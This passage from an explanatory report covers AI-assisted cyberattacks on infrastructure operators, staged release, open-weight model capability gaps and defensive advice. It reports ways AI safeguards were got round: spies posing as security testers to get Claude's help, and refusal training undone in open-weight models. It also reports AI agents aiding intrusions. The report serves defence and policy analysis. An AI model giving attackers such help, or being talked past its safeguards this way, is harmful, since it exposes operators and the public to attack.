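- Take systems off the internet if they don't need it, put the others behind a login service or company VPN, and keep track of what is connected and who owns it.
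- Fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days.
- Watch continuously for break-ins, and be able to isolate and restore systems while critical services keep running.
- Replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that staff cannot scan, patch or monitor, and assume in the meantime that someone may already have broken into them.
- Use passkeys, which replace passwords with a login tied to a device, and multi-factor authentication where passkeys are not possible.
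- Protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse the response to an attack.

The NCSC's Peter Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new and that only the urgency had changed. He advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, because it was probably out of date.

Patching an interlocking within hours is unrealistic, so disconnection from the internet matters most for equipment of this kind. Disconnection also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, which a patch cannot do. An agent on the internet cannot send commands to a signal cabinet that has no route to the internet, however good its exploits are.

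Disconnecting equipment makes routine work slower, though. If Harbour Transit removed remote access from all 60 of its cabinets, a technician would have to drive to each one to change a timing plan. A less disruptive option is to switch on a contractor's connection only while the contractor is working. Operators also have to find the connections they don't know about, and an intruder may still get in through the office network if it is poorly separated from the control network.

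In the air traffic failure, the fallback protected passengers much better than it protected the service. The failure made the network unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres while about 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Controllers brought them down safely with the radio and radar that still worked, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. But departures stopped for almost five hours, and airlines cancelled more than 9,000 flights that day, some of them for other reasons.

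Restoring a service often takes far longer than breaking it. In late November, an AI-assisted cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, according to the Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* from TRT Haber. On the fifth day, millions of benefit recipients still could not use many of the department's online services. The government has not named the attacker.

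A rehearsal can shorten the wait by exposing simple mistakes. Harbour Transit might discover, for example, that the only copy of its backup password is on the server it is trying to restore, or that no dispatcher under 40 has run the line by radio with a paper timetable.

### Staged release and safeguards

AI developers also try to keep their models' strongest hacking abilities away from attackers. In a staged release, a developer gives a model first to a small group, such as software makers and approved security researchers, and later to more people. OpenAI told reporters that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests, and users who want wider access must pass extra checks.

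Safeguards cannot reliably detect a user's intentions. An engineer checking Harbour Transit's web server for flaws may make the same requests as an attacker, and in 2025 Chinese spies got Claude's help by posing as security testers. Stricter filters stop more attackers but also hinder defenders who have not gone through the checks, likely including small operators.

### Open-weight models

Most of these controls disappear once a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and people who have the weights can often undo its refusal training. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

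In those tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On the simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Haigh later put the gap at four to six months and expected open-weight models to match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking abilities during 2027. Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so with a gap of that size they would catch up with it between mid-March and mid-May 2027.

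That date is uncertain. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was an early test of this. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined it in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

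| Test | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |
| V8 flaws exploited to run chosen code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

*Kimi K3 and leading US models in July 2026.*

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older, but fell short of Mythos Preview's first result in April. This fits AISI's estimate of the gap, although ten attempts is a small sample. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code through V8, which suggests that it was further behind on difficult exploits.

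The comparison also understates how useful Kimi K3 might be to a criminal. AISI and CAISI had switched off the US models' safeguards, which the public versions keep. Kimi K3 had its safeguards on, but they did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

For a poorly protected operator, the gap may hardly matter, because an attacker does not need Astra to try a factory password. The agents that broke into more than 100 websites in autumn 2026 seem to have used DeepSeek's inexpensive V4.1 Flash model.

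### What novices can do with agents

RAND's research suggests that agents have removed much of the need for hacking skill. In an earlier study, RAND gave novices and more technical users up to eight hours to work on a set of hacking exercises with the chatbots available in August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder exercises.

RAND then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process froze. RAND concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now do the same.

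RAND did not repeat the study with novices, so this is an inference from what the agent did. The inference is reasonable for the exercises, since the person contributed so little. It is weaker for real attacks, because nobody was defending the machines in the exercises and a developer's safeguards may be less strict for a practice exercise than for an attack on a company. A novice who got into Harbour Transit's network would also have to decide what to do there, though Claude helped with that too in Monterrey.

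### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Some experts expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Software makers have their own source code, which attackers often lack, and AI developers can stage releases so that software makers get the strongest models first. One fix can protect every customer. If makers repair old flaws faster than they write new ones, attackers will have fewer left to find. Warner expects more outages as companies hurry to patch, but thinks their systems will be safer in the end.

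According to IBTimes UK, criminals used an AI model to help find a zero-day flaw in a widely used administration tool. The flaw could have let them bypass two-factor authentication, but Google worked with the tool's maker and disrupted the plan before the criminals could use the flaw on a large scale.

The argument that attackers have the advantage rests on the time between finding a flaw and fixing the last affected machine. An attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated, and can search for it across thousands of organisations. With AI agents, that search takes little effort, but a safety assessor still takes as long as before to approve a new interlocking program. In November the head of the NCSC predicted AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed (NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026)).

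Both arguments can be right about different organisations. A browser maker owns its code, employs security engineers and can send an update to most users within days. When its AI agents find a flaw first, it can fix the flaw before attackers use it, so AI could well make the company safer overall.

Harbour Transit does not own the code in its signal controllers and cannot fix it. It might use an agent to check its office network, but access to a good model would not be enough. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), which summarises discussions with financial firms, stresses that the results also depend on the "harness", meaning the tools, workflows and controls around the model. Attackers need a harness too, but they can download Cairn or ARTEX for free and use the same one against many victims. Each operator has to adapt a harness to its own network and take care that it does not crash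 a controller.

A small operator would therefore gain more from defences that someone else runs. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that the NCSC plans such a defence, in which AI would first look for vulnerabilities and later fix them and contain break-ins. Cyber Shield could quickly find Harbour Transit's old test server, but the operator would still have to wait for the manufacturer of its signal cabinets to issue a fix for them.
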